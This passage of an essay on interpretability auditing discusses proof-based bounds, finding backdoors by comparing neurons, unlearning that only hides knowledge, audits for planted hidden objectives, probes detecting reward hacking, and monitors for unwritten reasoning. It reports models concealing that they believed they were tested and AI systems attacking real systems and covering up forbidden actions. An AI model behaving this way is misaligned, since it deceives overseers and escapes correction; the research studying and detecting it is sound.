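$$a=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad b=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad y=2a-b.$$

Here $a$ can never exceed 1 and $b$ can never be negative, so $y$ can never exceed 2. This proves a bound for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. It also rules out every rival hypothesis, however grue-like, on which this network outputs 3.

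The proof's limit of 2 is also twice as high as it needs to be. The proof treats $a$ and $b$ as if they could take their most extreme values together, but they depend on the same inputs. When $a$ is positive, $y$ equals $x_1-3x_2$, so its true maximum is 1. If each of 50 layers loosened the limit by another factor of two, the final limit would be about a quadrillion times too high. An exact calculation avoids this problem, but the computational complexity results discussed with Arvan's argument imply that it can take an impractically long time.

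Language models pose a further obstacle, because nobody knows how to write "the model never deceives anyone" as a condition on its outputs as precise as "the output never exceeds 2". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that better interpretability could greatly improve our ability to set bounds on the possible errors of AI systems, but such bounds do not yet exist for a large model's honesty.

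Auditors can learn something about a model from its weights without a proof. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours. Some had backdoors, which made them misbehave only when the input contained a certain trigger. Tests that leave out the trigger cannot reveal a backdoor, but the training that created it still changes the weights. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

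They also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. As with the bilingual model that stopped producing Korean, someone who tested the models' answers could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Arvan could fairly reply that someone still had to interpret the neurons. Shone and Dunlap chose them partly by looking at the passages of text that activated them most, and a neuron that responds to hospitals in those passages might respond to something else in text nobody has tried. Their comparison also needed a copy of the model from before the suspicious training, and a goal acquired before that copy was made might be present in both versions. Auditors therefore still rely on finite evidence when they interpret the weights. But the weights offer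 more than another batch of observations would, because they contain traces of behaviour that no test has triggered.

### Audits for hidden objectives

The best way to check an auditing method is to test it on a model when someone already knows what is wrong with that model. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a test of its audits on models it had trained to sabotage the company openly. Other researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and ask auditors to find it.

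*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for such investigations, built from two language models. The first turns a pattern of internal activity into a description in plain language, and the second tries to reconstruct the original activity from that description alone. The researchers trained the pair to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. AI agents with this tool did better than those with other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool also revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so.

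The training does not reward the descriptions for being true. If the first model wrote "doctor" when the activity represented a lawyer, and "lawyer" when it represented a doctor, the second could learn to reverse the swap and reconstruct the activity just as well. The same problem arises with the numerals that might stand for twice their usual numbers. In practice, both models begin as copies of the model under study, so they start with the ordinary meanings of words, and little in training pushes them away from those meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their findings from the Claude audit with independent methods. This inductive bias and the independent checks give some reason to believe the descriptions, which the reconstruction score alone could not.

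Finding a planted objective shows that the auditors' description of it agrees with the trainers'. It does not quite show that the model learned that objective and no other, because the trainers' examples, like any training data, fit more than one rule. The more practical worry is that planted objectives may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Using an auditing method on an ordinary model after testing it on planted objectives is a distribution shift.

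As a hypothetical example, suppose 1% of models have a harmful hidden objective, and an audit raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. If the audit detects 80% of harmful objectives, a model that passes has about a 0.2% chance of having one. If it detects 80% of planted objectives but only 20% of accidental ones, a model that passes has about a 0.8% chance of having an accidental one, only slightly below the 1% chance before the audit.

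### Choosing and testing an explanation

Both views give an auditor a reason to choose a class of mappings before looking at the results. On the statistical view, a free choice of mappings leads to overfitting. Suppose an auditor tries 10,000 wrong explanations, each with a 50% chance of predicting the result of any one intervention. About 10 will predict all of the first 10 results correctly, whereas a single wrong explanation chosen in advance would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. On the in-principle view, a claim that a network follows an algorithm is uninformative until the auditor specifies which mappings count, because without a restriction the claim is true of nearly every algorithm.

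Neither view determines which restriction is right. One option is to interpret neurons individually. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in 2026 that networks are much tidier than researchers had believed. In a preliminary audit, he estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. If so, neurons would be a natural choice of variables. But thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the excitement over this work was excessive, and warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with the much lower figures from earlier research. In the small network that Sutter and colleagues trained to compare pairs of objects, mappings that used individual neurons generally gave the worst match. Strict restrictions can miss an algorithm that the network implements, while loose ones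 can produce false positives.

Restricting the mappings to linear ones also does not distinguish an agent that maximizes $R$ from one that minimizes $-R$. Reversing the sign of a variable is a linear operation, so if an auditor can use one linear mapping to identify a stored reward and a step that picks the largest value, they can use another to identify the negative reward and a step that picks the smallest.

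A good match on the data used to find an explanation is weak evidence for it, so the next step is to test the explanation on new inputs and new interventions. In the example of the 10,000 wrong explanations, 20 more interventions would almost certainly eliminate the ten that fit by luck, but not an explanation that agrees with the truth about every intervention of that kind. Those cases need a different kind of test, such as disabling a circuit or retraining a copy of the model. The random networks are also a useful control, because if a method finds the same algorithm in an untrained copy of the network, its success with the trained one does not support the explanation.

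An audit report should also mention the rival explanations that its tests did not rule out. A statistician would want those that predict different behaviour in some situation the system might meet, since they show where to test next. Someone who holds the in-principle view would also want those that make the same predictions, so that readers don't assume the auditor's preferred explanation is the only one possible. There could be endlessly many of these, but one clear example is enough to show that alternatives exist.

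The two views differ most over how to word a finding. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect the signal while the model works. Anybody can test the claim "this signal predicts cheating" on new tasks, and the claim would be useful whatever the signal turned out to be. "The model knows that it is cheating" is a stronger claim, because the signal might instead reflect an unusual kind of task, or the model's recognition that it is using a shortcut it takes to be allowed. A statistician could use the stronger claim as a summary if it led to better predictions, for example about what the model would say when questioned. On the in-principle view, an auditor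 should report only that the signal predicts cheating.

### The December 2026 update from Anthropic

The large laboratories have moved towards the more modest kind of claim, mostly for practical reasons. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to concrete problems, measuring its progress by experiment (Smith et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

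Models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes its written reasoning a poorer guide to how it thinks. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Such a monitor needs to give a warning often enough when something is wrong, which it can do without a unique explanation of the model. Researchers can measure how often it succeeds.

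Lindsey writes that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Suppose a Claude model broke into a real system, and investigators wanted to know whether it believed it was in a simulation. They could use unrelated text to identify the activity that represents "this is real", fix that mapping, and then check whether the same activity was present just before the break-in. If it was, a mistaken belief that the system was simulated would be a much less likely explanation, but the model's goal would still be uncertain. It might have cared only about completing the exercise, or it might have noticed the danger and misjudged what its instructions permitted.
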